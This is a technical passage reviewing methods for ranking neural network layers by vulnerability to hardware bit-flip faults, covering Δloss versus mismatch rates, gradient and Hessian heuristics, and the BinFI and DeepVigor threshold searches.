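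The stricter measures suit other uses. If a budget covers three layers, top-three overlap directly measures how well two rankings agree on which three to protect. Kendall's tau is more useful when the full order matters, as in a study of whether vulnerability rises with depth, but it penalizes swaps among harmless layers as heavily as swaps among dangerous ones. A layer ranking has only a few dozen entries, so calculating all three measures takes little effort.

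The 2021 results don't include a rank correlation or a top-$k$ overlap between Δloss and mismatch, for feature maps or for layers. So they are good evidence that Δloss picks a good set of feature maps to protect, but weaker evidence that it ranks the layers correctly.

### When the two measures rank layers in opposite orders

Ranking layers by their average change in loss can put them in the wrong order. Suppose an engineer injects 1,000 faults into each of two layers that do the same amount of arithmetic. In layer A, every fault changes the loss by 0.05 and none changes the top class. In layer B, 10 faults change the top class, each with a loss change of 2.0, and the other 990 have no effect. The average change in loss is 0.05 for layer A and 0.02 for layer B, so layer A ranks as more vulnerable even though only faults in layer B change the top class.

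| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss change | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 1% |
| Rank by Δloss | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by mismatch | 2 | 1 |

Layer A produces frequent small disturbances and layer B produces rare large ones, and the two measures weigh them differently. More injections with the same pattern wouldn't change either ranking.

A complete reversal like the one in the table needs a test set in which almost no images have a small gap in confidence between the top two classes. A loss increase of 0.05, as in layer A, lowers a confidence of 45% to about 42.8%. If the runner-up class gains what the correct class loses, the gap between them shrinks by about 4.4 percentage points, which changes the answer on any image with a smaller gap. If 1% of the test images have gaps that small, layer A has a mismatch rate of about 1%, the same as layer B.

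The same reasoning probably explains why Δloss works as well as it does. When errors are small, doubling their size roughly doubles the share of images whose answers they can change, so the loss change and the mismatch rate rise together. This no longer holds for large errors, because once a fault has changed the top class, a bigger error keeps increasing the loss without adding to the mismatch count.

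Reversals are therefore most likely between layers whose errors differ greatly in size. In AlexNet, for example, Δloss could overstate the vulnerability of the first two layers, where normalization keeps errors small, although the published results don't show whether it does.

### Arbitrary units, gains in confidence and very large losses

A Δloss of 0.02 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of a wrong answer. Mahmoud and colleagues say their network totals are in an arbitrary unit and suggest a small separate experiment to convert them into probabilities. In the simplest version, an engineer would inject enough faults into a few layers to measure their mismatch rates, then find the factor that converts Δloss into those rates.

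Ranking layers by Δloss is reliable only to the extent that the factor is the same in every layer. In the invented example, it is 0.5 for layer B, since 0.02 × 0.5 gives 1%, and zero for layer A. Measuring the factor in several layers tests the proxy and takes little compute. If the goal is a failure rate, estimating mismatch directly with a more efficient sample may be better. The sample Bires and colleagues use, for example, needed on average 44.9 times fewer activation injections than the data-aware plan.

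Comparing whole networks by Δloss is even riskier. Mahmoud and colleagues report a total vulnerability of 0.00621 for AlexNet and 0.0000379 for ResNet50, and conclude that ResNet50 can be about 164 times as resilient. But the 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues lists mismatch probabilities of 0.8% for AlexNet and 0.25% for ResNet50, both in INT8, a ratio of only about three. Differences in the experiments may explain part of this 50-fold gap, but it is a strong reason to convert Δloss to mismatch probability before using it to choose a network.

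The absolute value in the formula also counts improvements as damage. A fault that raises the confidence in the correct class from 58% to 83% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 83% to 58%. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the absolute value to capture the size of the disturbance. Removing it would be worse, because increases and decreases in loss would cancel, and a layer with large errors in both directions could score near zero. An engineer could instead count only the increases in loss, using the same data.

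Very large losses can also distort the average. If one fault in a thousand lowers the correct class's probability to one in a billion, the loss rises by about 20.7. That fault adds 0.0207 to the layer's Δloss, slightly more than all ten mismatches in layer B together. It adds only one to the mismatch count, like any other wrong answer.

INT8 limits the problem because its errors are bounded. In FP32 without a range check, one exponent flip can make the loss extremely large, infinite or undefined, which makes the whole layer's average useless. The 2021 convergence results therefore don't apply to unclamped FP32. Capping each loss change would keep the average stable, but the engineer has to choose the cap, and a low one makes Δloss more like a mismatch count.

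### The check on held-out images

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether a selection made with Δloss protects against real mismatches on new images. They split the 50,000 ImageNet test images into 40,000 for the analysis and 10,000 to stand in for deployment. They used the first set to rank the feature maps by Δloss and predict how much of the vulnerability each possible selection would cover. They then made 10 million random injections per network on the second set and measured the share of mismatches that began in the selected feature maps.

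Predicted and measured coverage were close in all seven networks, and the researchers concluded that Δloss is an excellent alternative to counting mismatches. This is the best evidence for the proxy because the test used new images and measured the outcome that matters in use. It also partly answers the worry about reversals, because measured coverage would have fallen short of the prediction if Δloss often ranked harmless feature maps above dangerous ones.

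The check is less informative about how feature maps rank by vulnerability. At a mismatch rate of 0.25%, 10 million injections into ResNet50 produce about 25,000 mismatches, or roughly one per feature map. That is enough to test the coverage of a large selection of feature maps, but far too few to tell whether one feature map is more vulnerable than another. Errors in the estimates for individual feature maps can also cancel when thousands are added together.

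The same injections would produce an average of about 470 mismatches in each of ResNet50's 53 convolutional layers, enough to compare many of them. However, the published analysis stops at coverage. Its map of vulnerability across ResNet50's layers, the basis for the finding that earlier layers are generally more vulnerable, uses only Δloss.

*HarDNN* has another held-out comparison, but it is less convincing because the baseline was a Δloss ranking from a second set of images. Estimates from the first set were an average of 0.4% away from that baseline with Δloss and 0.6% away with mismatches. This mostly shows that Δloss gives consistent results on different images.

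### Tests on other networks and formats

Later researchers have often adopted Δloss because of these results. The comparison of block floating point and AdaptivFloat, described earlier, used it to score layers. Wasim, Soboka and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Resilience Properties of Text-Guided Image Classifiers*, used it to evaluate a new way of training. They initialized a network's classification layer with numerical descriptions of each class produced by a language model and a text encoder, and reported that the last layer became 5.5 times as reliable on average, and up to 14 times.

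They compared layers by Δloss, with 4,096 injections in each, and averaged the results across layers to score a whole network. They write that Δloss carries the same information as mismatches and is simple to convert back. That conversion relies on the constant factor discussed above, which may differ between networks trained differently. The 5.5-fold gain is a ratio of loss changes, so the mismatch rate may have fallen by more or less than that.

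In *ALBERTA*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures on a different kind of network. One of them had also helped introduce Δloss. They tested DeiT-Base and the smaller DeiT-Tiny, which process an image through a stack of 12 similar blocks. They used FP32 but discarded errors outside each layer's normal range, assuming a range check would catch them. They made 102,400 injections into each layer.

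In 22 of DeiT-Base's 50 layers, none of those injections caused a mismatch, and these layers were scattered through the network. The least vulnerable layers by Δloss instead formed one continuous stretch, from the third block to the middle of the eighth. Liu and colleagues write that they don't fully understand the difference, and they propose finer-grained injections to investigate it.

Chance could explain much of it. If neighbouring layers all have true mismatch rates near one in 100,000, each would produce about one mismatch on average in this campaign, and over a third would produce none. The layers with zero mismatches would then look randomly scattered even though all the layers in that stretch are equally safe. In that case, Δloss would be the more accurate measure. But the data can't rule out that Δloss and mismatch really do rank these layers differently, because 22 layers tie at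 zero mismatches.

This limits how far anyone can test the proxy, because Δloss saves the most injections in the layers where mismatches are rarest, and the reference is weakest there. The order of these layers matters little for protection, though. A layer with no mismatches in 102,400 injections probably has a true rate below 0.0045%, while Liu and colleagues estimate that one error changes DeiT-Base's answer 0.98% of the time. Even if the 22 layers did all of the network's arithmetic, they would account for less than 0.5% of those changes.

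The mismatch results are clear for the vulnerable layers, which matter more. The last layer of DeiT-Base, which produces the class scores, had the highest mismatch rate. For DeiT-Tiny, Liu and colleagues plotted how much vulnerability an engineer would cover by duplicating layers in the order given by each measure. They left out the last layer, reasoning that it always needs protection, and didn't report a number for the gap between the two curves.

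*ALBERTA* also prints the Δloss formula without the absolute value. As printed, the formula would give a negative score to a layer whose faults raise the loss, although *ALBERTA* defines larger values as greater vulnerability. This is probably a printing error, but anyone writing code from the paper should restore the absolute value.

For classifiers, Δloss is safest as a first pass. An engineer can record both Δloss and output mismatches for every injection, use Δloss to find the layers that might matter, and then keep injecting faults into those layers until there are enough mismatches to rank them. The loss changes from the first pass also show whether a few extreme values account for most of any layer's score.

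Mahmoud and colleagues also hoped that Δloss would help with networks that don't choose a single class, where counting changed answers is awkward. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and object detectors have a training loss that an injector could compare with the loss from the golden run. The convergence and coverage tests used only image classifiers, though, and a detector's loss combines errors in position with errors in class. Before relying on Δloss for a detector, an engineer would have to show that larger changes go with more missed objects or false boxes.

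## Estimating vulnerability without injecting faults

Even with Δloss, a fault-injection campaign on a large network takes millions of runs. Gradients can give a rough ranking of layers from fault-free runs. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes as that activation changes. Training software computes this gradient for every activation in the network in one backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers.

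If a fault adds an error of size $e$ to an activation $a$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx e\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear near the fault-free value. If the gradient is 0.02 and a fault raises the activation from 1 to 4, the estimated change in loss is 0.06. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all 11 million of ResNet50's activations on an image, whereas injecting one error into each would take 11 million runs.

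To score a layer, an engineer averages the absolute gradients over its activations and many images. Without the absolute value, positive and negative gradients would cancel. As with Δloss, the engineer then multiplies the score by the layer's share of MACs.

The typical error size also differs between layers. In INT8, flipping bit $k$ (counting from 0) changes the value by $2^k$ steps, so a random flip changes it by 31.9 steps on average, an eighth of the layer's full range. If each layer has its own step size, layers with wider ranges get larger errors. In AlexNet, the range of fault-free values is about 60 times as wide in the first layer as in the last. A ranking by gradient alone leaves this factor out, but multiplying each layer's average gradient by its range would include it.

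### Where the straight line fails

The final scores of a classifier are the easiest place to check the estimate, because the loss has a simple formula there. Suppose an error lowers the correct class's score by $e$ and leaves the other scores alone. If the fault-free confidence is $p$, the gradient has size $1-p$. Adding the second-order term, which accounts for the curve of the loss, gives

$$\Delta L \approx (1-p)\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,e^2$$

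| Fault-free confidence | Drop in score | True loss change | First-order estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 83% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| 83% | 20 | 18.2 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The first-order estimate is close for small errors but only about a quarter of the true value for a drop of 5. Adding the second-order term improves the estimate up to that point but makes it too high for a drop of 20, because the loss grows only linearly once the correct class has lost nearly all its probability, while the second-order term grows with $e^2$.

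In the last row, the softmax is saturated: the correct class has almost all the probability. Small changes in the scores then barely affect the loss, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate is about 300 times too low. Saturation probably distorts a ranking of layers less than it distorts the estimates themselves. When only two classes matter, it shrinks an image's gradients by the same factor in every layer, so images that the network classifies confidently count for less in the average.

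Rectifiers cause errors that do differ between layers. If an activation is −0.5 before a rectifier, the rectifier outputs 0 and small changes make no difference, so the gradient is zero. But a fault that raises the activation to 3 also raises the output to 3. A fault that lowers an activation from 0.5 to −5 reduces the output by only 0.5, so the estimate is 11 times too large. Max pooling has the same problem, since every value that isn't the largest in its window has a zero gradient until a fault makes it the largest.

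Large exponent flips make the estimate meaningless. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 in FP32 adds about 2.6 × 10³⁸, and multiplying that by any ordinary gradient gives an absurd loss. In INT8, flipping one of the four lowest bits changes a value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a linear approximation may be accurate. Faults in the highest bits cause most of the mismatches, but the approximation is least reliable for them.

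### The heuristics in *HarDNN*

In *HarDNN* (2020), Mahmoud and colleagues tested six ways to rank feature maps without injecting faults. They ran these methods on the same kind of hardware as their injection campaigns, which used about 2,000 injections per feature map.

| Method | Score for a feature map | Hours, GoogleNet | Hours, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | Highest value seen on the sample images | 0.01 | 2.50 |
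| Activation range | Highest value minus lowest value | 0.01 | 2.50 |
| L2 norm | Square root of the sum of squared activations, averaged over images | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | Average absolute gradient of the loss | 0.08 | 2.50 |
| Noise gain | Sensitivity of the class ranking to random noise | 3.50 | 15.38 |
| Modified gain | Noise gain with each term multiplied by the squared activation | 4.50 | 16.98 |
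| Injection (Δloss or mismatch) | Measured effect of faults | 8.20 | 35.5 |

The first three methods need only forward passes. Ranking by the largest activation assumes that errors do more harm in feature maps with large values. The range limits how big an error can be after conversion to INT8, and the L2 norm measures the overall size of the activations. None of the three accounts for the layers after the feature map, so they don't measure whether an error in the map would reach the output.

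Noise gain is more elaborate. Suppose the network's top class is $\hat y$ and every activation in a feature map $F$ receives random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability $p_m$ that the top class changes then satisfies

$$p_m \le \sigma^2 E_F, \qquad E_F = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i\neq\hat y}\frac{1}{g_i^2}\sum_{a\in F}\left(\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial a}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the final scores of the top class and class $i$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over images.

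A bound of this form follows from Chebyshev's inequality. To first order, the noise shifts the gap between class $i$ and the top class by the sum of each activation's noise times the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation. If the noise is independent between activations, the variance of this shift is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared gradients. By the inequality, the probability that the shift is at least as large as the gap is then at most the variance divided by the square of the gap. Adding these limits over every class except the top one gives the bound.

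Suppose a feature map's squared gradients add up to 0.01 for the runner-up class, which is 2 points behind the top class, and to 0.02 for a third class, which is 5 points behind. Dividing each sum by the square of the gap gives 0.0025 and 0.0008, so with a noise variance of 1 the top class changes at most 0.33% of the time. If the runner-up were only 0.05 points behind, its term alone would be 4, and an upper limit of 400% is useless for a probability. If one image in a thousand were like this and the rest were like the first example, the average would more than double, so the score can depend heavily on a few near-ties.

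The bound also assumes that the noise is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, averages zero, and does not depend on the activation's value. A bit flip breaks these conditions because it can add an error of half the range, in a direction that depends on the original value. A single fault also corrupts only one activation, whereas $E_F$ sums over noise on all of them, so larger feature maps get higher scores. Multiplying the noise gain by the MAC share would then count the feature map's size twice, unless the gain is first divided by the number of activations.

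Modified gain addresses one of these conditions. When a fault replaces an activation with a random value, the error depends on the original value. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the same bound still holds if each squared gradient is multiplied by the squared activation.

### Accuracy and cost

The heuristics were much less accurate than injection. Mahmoud and colleagues used the curve distance described earlier to compare each method's ranking with a Δloss ranking from other images. Injection was 0.004 away when scored by Δloss and 0.006 when scored by mismatches. Gradient was the best heuristic overall, at 0.067, and heuristics that use a backward pass were generally better than those that don't. A random order would be about 0.23 away, so gradients carry useful information about vulnerability.

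These distances favour Δloss, because the reference was also a Δloss ranking. Δloss is itself a proxy for mismatches, so a heuristic could score worse for disagreeing with Δloss even where Δloss was wrong. But this advantage is too small to explain a tenfold gap, since mismatches also scored 0.006 against the same reference. In their 2021 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the heuristics with mismatch counts and found that none was accurate enough. They left the heuristics out of the evaluation, partly to save space, and did not report the distances.

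The gradient heuristic also saves less time than it appears to. On ResNet50, it took 2.5 hours, compared with 35.5 for fault injection. At the same injection speed, a Δloss campaign with 64 injections per feature map would take about 1.1 hours. In the 2021 results, the average distance of such a campaign from the mismatch reference was below 7%, similar to the gradient's 0.067. The two references differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but on this network a small injection campaign seems to be about as accurate as the best heuristic and takes less than half the time.

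Gradient does better on GoogleNet, where it took about 5 minutes and the 64-injection campaign would take about 15 minutes. The 2.5 hours it took on ResNet50 may also be due more to the implementation than to the method, because finding the largest activation took just as long, even though it needs the same forward passes as the L2 norm, which took about a minute.

Noise gain is slow to compute because it needs a separate backward pass for every class except the predicted one, or 999 passes per image on ImageNet. The implementation also had to process images one at a time. It took about 15 hours on ResNet50, while the Δloss campaign that came within 1% of the mismatch reference took roughly 7 hours.

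### Multiplying a value by its gradient

Some methods multiply each value by its gradient, which partly accounts for error size. Setting an activation $a$ to zero is an error of $-a$, so the loss changes by about $-a$ times the gradient. Engineers call these products Taylor scores, after the Taylor series that gives the first- and second-order terms. Researchers first used them for pruning, which removes the parts of a network that matter least.

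Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, applied the idea to attackers who deliberately flip bits in stored weights. These attacks usually reverse a weight's sign. Changing $w$ to $-w$ changes the loss by about $-2wg$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. They scored each weight by $(wg)^2$ and each layer by the average of its five highest scores, because the attack rarely hit one layer more than about five times.

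Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared the scores with where bit-flip attacks landed in 50 runs on ResNet20, a small image classifier. The two layers with the highest scores were also the ones attacked most often. On MobileNetV2, monitoring the five highest-scoring of 53 layers was enough to detect every attack. However, some agreement was almost guaranteed, because the attack chooses bits by their gradients and the scores also use gradients. The study excluded random faults because random flips do little damage to accuracy.

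Baek, Chen and colleagues, in *FT-DeepNets*, started from a second-order formula and approximated the Hessian with the squared gradient. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and its diagonal measures how sharply the loss curves as each value changes. Their score for a channel adds up

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right)^2$$

over its activations. Despite its origin, this is half the square of the first-order effect of setting each activation to zero.

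They tested the score on two object detectors by duplicating half the channels in every layer and then setting random weights and activations to zero. Accuracy stayed higher when they used the score to choose which channels to duplicate than when they chose at random. Choosing by total weight size or by how evenly the activation values were spread also beat random choice. The test provides no evidence about layer rankings, because they duplicated the same share of channels in every layer. Setting a value to zero is also a mild fault, since the error can't be larger than the value itself.

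Relevance propagation starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the activations of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this back to the input. In a ReLU network, the basic version gives each activation a relevance equal to its value times its gradient. It therefore shares the main weakness of Taylor scores for bit flips, because it measures an activation's current contribution and misses what would happen if the activation became much larger.

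Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, in *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management*, predicted how resilient individual neurons were and protected neurons according to the predictions. They tested this by simulating hardware faults in networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a more relevant check than attacks or zeroed channels. They report that their method was significantly more accurate than existing ones. Because they tested which neurons to protect, their results don't rank layers by vulnerability.

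### Attribution methods and exhaustive layer rankings

*SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) directly tested whether such scores rank whole layers correctly. It compared ten scores, most of them adapted from attribution methods, which are used to explain which parts of an image led to a prediction. The scores included weight size, gradient, weight times gradient, and GradCAM++, which uses higher powers of the gradient. Others averaged gradients along a path towards zero or under added noise.

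The true rankings came from thousands of tiny networks, each with two to six blocks or layers, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Layers were disturbed one at a time, by setting some values to zero, adding small noise to every value, or making large changes to some values, and then ranked by the effect on accuracy. A score counted as correct for a network only if it put every layer in the right position.

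| Network type | Disturbance | Weight size | Gradient | GradCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Large changes to some activations | 82% | 82% | 33% |
| Plain | Large changes to some weights | 32% | 60% | 33% |
| With skip connections | Large changes to some weights | 30% | 30% | 72% |
| Transformer | Large changes to some weights | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All types and disturbances | | 35% | 43% | 43% |

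Skip connections, which ResNet50 also has, let a layer's input bypass the next few layers. Transformers are networks built from attention layers. If the plain networks were split equally among depths of two to six layers, random guessing would get the whole order right about 14% of the time. So 82% is good, but ranking layers by weight size did equally well without using any data. This suggests the order in these plain networks was easy to guess, perhaps because it mostly followed the layers' positions or widths. Yvinec and colleagues tested disturbed activations, the usual fault model for layer rankings, only on the plain networks.

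They also had to turn thousands of weight scores into one score per layer. Taking the highest score in the layer worked best, with 39.8% of orders correct on average, compared with 37.1% for the mean. The mean would be more natural for a single random bit flip, which is equally likely to hit any weight. But the disturbances in this test usually affected many values in a layer at once, which may explain the difference.

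In a second test, Yvinec and colleagues used random bit flips in ResNet-50. They ranked its layers by each score, assumed that repeating the calculations in the top-ranked layers would catch any error there, and measured accuracy as they left more layers unchecked. The weight-times-gradient and GradCAM++ scores did well. With a good ranking, checking 17 of the 52 layers kept the accuracy loss below 1%.

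Plain gradient tied for the best average on the tiny networks but performed worst on ResNet-50. Yvinec and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line problem, since a gradient measures only the effect of small changes and the bit flips caused huge ones. Their gradients also covered only weights, while the flips hit activations too. This test is the closest to real faults, but it measured the accuracy left after protection, so it can't show whether any score ranked the layers correctly.

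### Hessian scores for stored bits

The second-order term matters more for weights than for activations. Training adjusts the weights until the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so for a trained network the first-order term nearly cancels when averaged over the training images, but the second-order term doesn't. For an error in one weight, the second-order term is half the error squared times that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. The full Hessian is too large to store, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

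Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, avoided this by computing only the directions in which the loss curves most steeply (the top eigenvectors $v_i$ of the Hessian) and the curvature along each one (the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$). The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of weights. If $\theta$ is the list of all weights, their scores are

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot\theta)\,v_i$$

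If every eigenvector were included, this would equal the Hessian multiplied by $\theta$. A weight's score therefore includes its interactions with all the other weights, so it doesn't measure the second-order effect of flipping that weight alone. The justification for the score is empirical.

Weng and colleagues rank individual bits by putting the highest bits of all the weights first, sorted by score, then all the second-highest bits, and so on. They built the tool for small networks that run entirely on one chip. Their main example is a network that will compress sensor data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a flipped weight stays wrong until the chip reloads its weights, which it does every four hours.

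To find the true order of the bits by vulnerability, they flipped every weight bit, one at a time, in three versions of the CERN network and in a five-layer image classifier with 459,520 weight bits. For the CERN networks, they measured how much worse the reconstructed sensor data became. For the classifier, they counted wrong answers on 8,313 images that it normally gets right. The table gives each ranking's rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Ranking by position uses only the bit's place in the number and breaks ties by the order in which the software stores the weights.

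| Network | Position, all bits | Gradient, all bits | Hessian, all bits | Position, top bit | Gradient, top bit | Hessian, top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, small | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| CERN, medium | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CERN, large | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Image classifier | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

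Across all bits, the Hessian adds almost no information beyond the bit's position. It is much more useful for identifying the weights whose top bits matter most, at least in the CERN networks. (For the medium network's top bit, the paper's text gives a correlation of 0.508 instead of 0.75.) The gradient was nearly as good as the Hessian throughout.

For the image classifier, listing the top bits in storage order, from the first layer to the last, gave a correlation of 0.68, close to the Hessian's 0.70. For the three lowest bit positions, storage order did better than the Hessian. Earlier layers in this network must have been generally more sensitive, and much of the Hessian's success may come from detecting that. Anyone testing a new layer heuristic should compare it with plain layer order before crediting its mathematics for good results.

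Weng and colleagues also provide a score for whole layers, the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature over all of a layer's weights. They say a higher trace means a more sensitive layer, but their experiments test only the ranking of bits.

The Hessian did help find the worst faults quickly. In the medium CERN network, flipping bits in the order ranked by the Hessian found the most sensitive 1% after trying about 18% of all the bits. BinFI, which searches each weight for the point above which flips do harm, needed about 41% and missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits.

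The data-aware sampling plan described earlier did worst in this comparison, but Ruospo and colleagues designed it to estimate failure rates from a random sample, not to find the most dangerous bits first. The results still support the concern that the size of a weight change predicts harm less well in narrow formats. In the small CERN network, all 10,240 bits were sensitive, and the plan left 37% of them untested.

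### Using heuristics to place injections

Using a heuristic to choose where to inject faults is safer than using it to replace injection. If the engineer gives every fault some chance of selection and corrects for the uneven sampling, a poor heuristic wastes injections but doesn't bias the result. In TreeFI, for example, the risk score only divides the injections among groups of values, and the measured mismatches determine each layer's rate.

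Gradient or Taylor scores could guide the sampling of layers in the same way. An engineer might run a few minutes of backward passes, inject more faults into layers whose scores are high or close together, and still inject a minimum number into every layer. That minimum matters most for layers just before rectifiers or max pooling, where a fault can be harmful even though the gradient is zero.

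## Finding the size of error that changes the output

Gradient estimates fail for large errors because they assume that doubling an error doubles its effect. A weaker assumption is that a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one in the same direction. If that holds, each activation has two thresholds for a given image, one for positive errors and one for negative. Only errors beyond these thresholds change the top class.

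Suppose "car" leads "truck" by 2 points in the final scores, and each unit added to an activation narrows that lead by 0.25. The upper threshold is then an error of +8. Lowering the activation narrows the lead over a third class, "bus", and the two scores are equal at the lower threshold of −1. If the activation is 0.75 in FP32, flipping the sign bit causes an error of −1.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit causes an error of about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Every other flip changes the value by 0.75 or less. Two of the 32 bits are therefore critical, meaning that flipping either one changes the predicted class. Once the thresholds are known, finding the critical bits takes 32 comparisons and no further runs of the network.

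### BinFI's search over bit positions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, used this assumption to find critical bits without trying them all. A function is monotonic if its output never changes direction as its input grows. Multiplying by a weight, applying a rectifier, taking a maximum and averaging are all monotonic. So is batch normalization in a trained network, because it only multiplies by one fixed number and adds another. A chain of such steps should keep errors in order of size. For two errors $x$ and $y$ in the same value, the assumption is

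$$|EP(x)| \ge |EP(y)| \quad\text{when } x > y \gg 0 \text{ or } x < y \ll 0$$

where $EP$ is the change that an error causes at the network's output. The condition leaves out errors near zero, which Chen and colleagues expect to be harmless.

For a positive number, flipping a 0 raises the value and flipping a 1 lowers it, so BinFI searches the zeros and the ones separately. In each group, it flips the middle bit and runs the network. If the predicted class changes, BinFI marks all the higher bits in the group as critical and moves to a lower bit. If the class stays the same, it moves to a higher bit.

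Chen and colleagues used a format with a sign bit, 21 bits before the binary point and 10 after it. In this format, the value 5.25 has 28 zeros and three ones, not counting the sign bit. Suppose errors above +50 or below −3 change the class, but the search doesn't know these limits in advance.

| Run | Bit flipped | Error | Class changes? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14th of the 28 zeros | +128 | Yes | Try a lower bit |
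| 2 | 21st zero | +0.125 | No | Try a higher bit |
| 3 | 17th zero | +16 | No | Try a higher bit |
| 4 | 15th zero | +64 | Yes | Try a lower bit |
| 5 | 16th zero | +32 | No | Stop: the top 15 zeros are critical |
| 6 | Middle of the three ones | −1 | No | Try a higher bit |
| 7 | Highest one | −4 | Yes | Stop: one critical bit |

Seven runs classify all 31 bits, 16 of them as critical.

Chen and colleagues tested BinFI on eight models with ten inputs each, including AlexNet, two VGG networks and two networks that steer cars. To check its results, they also flipped every bit in the parts they tested. In VGG16 they tested only the first 100 values of each chosen operation, because a full campaign on one operation and one image would have taken more than 276,525 hours. On average, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits in the driving-related networks, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical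 were critical. It needed about a fifth as many runs as the exhaustive campaign.

Random injection with the same number of runs as BinFI found about 19% of the critical bits. Even with as many random flips as there were bits, it found only about 63%, because random draws repeat some bits and miss others. But ranking layers requires each layer's rate, not a list of its critical bits. For one steering network, BinFI's estimate of the overall rate was off by 0.049 percentage points, and random injection with a quarter of the runs was off by 0.095. Chen and colleagues recommend random injection when only the overall rate matters.

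The savings also depend on the number format. In VGG11 with 16-bit values, BinFI needed 3.6 times fewer runs than exhaustive injection, and with 64-bit values it needed 9.7 times fewer. An INT8 value has only seven bits besides the sign, and searching both groups would take up to five runs, so BinFI would save little.

### DeepVigor: a range of harmless errors for each neuron

BinFI has to search again for each value on each image, and its result applies only to flips of single bits. Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023), in *DeepVigor*, searched for the thresholds themselves, which apply to any fault that changes one neuron's output. Their method has four steps:

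1. Add 10,000 to the neuron's output, run the network on a batch of images and calculate a gradient that compares the fault-free top class with the other classes. Repeat with −10,000. If the gradient is zero on more than 98% of the images, treat the neuron as harmless. Otherwise, the sign of the gradient shows whether the threshold is nearer to zero than 10,000 or farther away.

2. For each remaining neuron and image, find the positive and negative thresholds with a logarithmic search, looking as far as ±500,000 and stopping within 0.05 of the answer.

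3. Combine the images. If the positive threshold is 8 on one image and 20 on another, errors below 8 are non-vulnerable, errors above 20 are vulnerable and errors in between are "semi-vulnerable", because their effect depends on the image.

4. Calculate the error from flipping each bit of each activation and look up which range it falls in. This step doesn't propagate the error through the network.

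The vulnerability factor of a layer is then the share of its bit flips that fall in the vulnerable range:

$$LVF = \frac{\text{vulnerable bits in the layer}}{\text{images} \times \text{neurons} \times 32}$$

The same count for one neuron or one bit position gives its own factor. All of these are propagation probabilities.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues checked the ranges by injecting random bit flips into six small networks, the largest a VGG-16 that sorts tiny photos into 100 classes. At least 99.95% of the faults in the non-vulnerable range left the class unchanged, and at least 99.95% of those in the vulnerable range changed it. The results were almost the same on new images. This strongly supports using thresholds, although these percentages don't cover faults in the semi-vulnerable range. In AlexNet, the layer factors also closely followed the accuracy lost in a separate injection campaign.

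The search took an average of 9.1 runs per neuron. Exhaustive injection, which flips every bit, took 32, so the search was only about 3.5 times as fast. The search is still far too slow for a network with millions of neurons.

### DeepVigor+: fewer candidates and a sample of channels

*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) made the method faster by approximating the errors and sampling the neurons, and extended it to weights.

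The method first finds which errors can occur at a neuron's output. Flipping a bit in one input changes that input by $\epsilon$, and the neuron multiplies the change by a weight $w$, so its output changes by $\epsilon w$. The method flips the same bit position in all the neuron's inputs at once, multiplies each change by the corresponding weight, and repeats this for all 32 positions. It then sorts the resulting errors into bins whose edges are powers of two, from $\pm 2^{-10}$ to $\pm 2^{10}$. It ignores errors with magnitudes below this range and counts all those above it as harmful.

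The next step finds the thresholds among those powers of two. The method adds 1 to the neuron's output and runs the network. If a gradient check finds no effect, the method skips the search. If the class changes, the threshold is below 1; otherwise it is above 1. The method then tries the middle candidate in that half and moves along the list until it finds where the class changes.

Finally, it calculates the share of errors beyond the thresholds:

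$$VF = 1 - \big(F(\delta^+) - F(\delta^-)\big)$$

Here $F(\delta)$ is the share of possible errors below $\delta$, and $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ are the upper and lower thresholds. If 98% of the errors are below the upper threshold and 1% are below the lower one, the vulnerability factor is 2% + 1% = 3%.

A faulty weight is harder to handle because it can corrupt every activation in an output channel (a feature map). DeepVigor+ adds the same error to every activation in the channel and searches for the thresholds as before. In a real fault, though, the error at each position depends on the input there and is zero wherever the input is zero.

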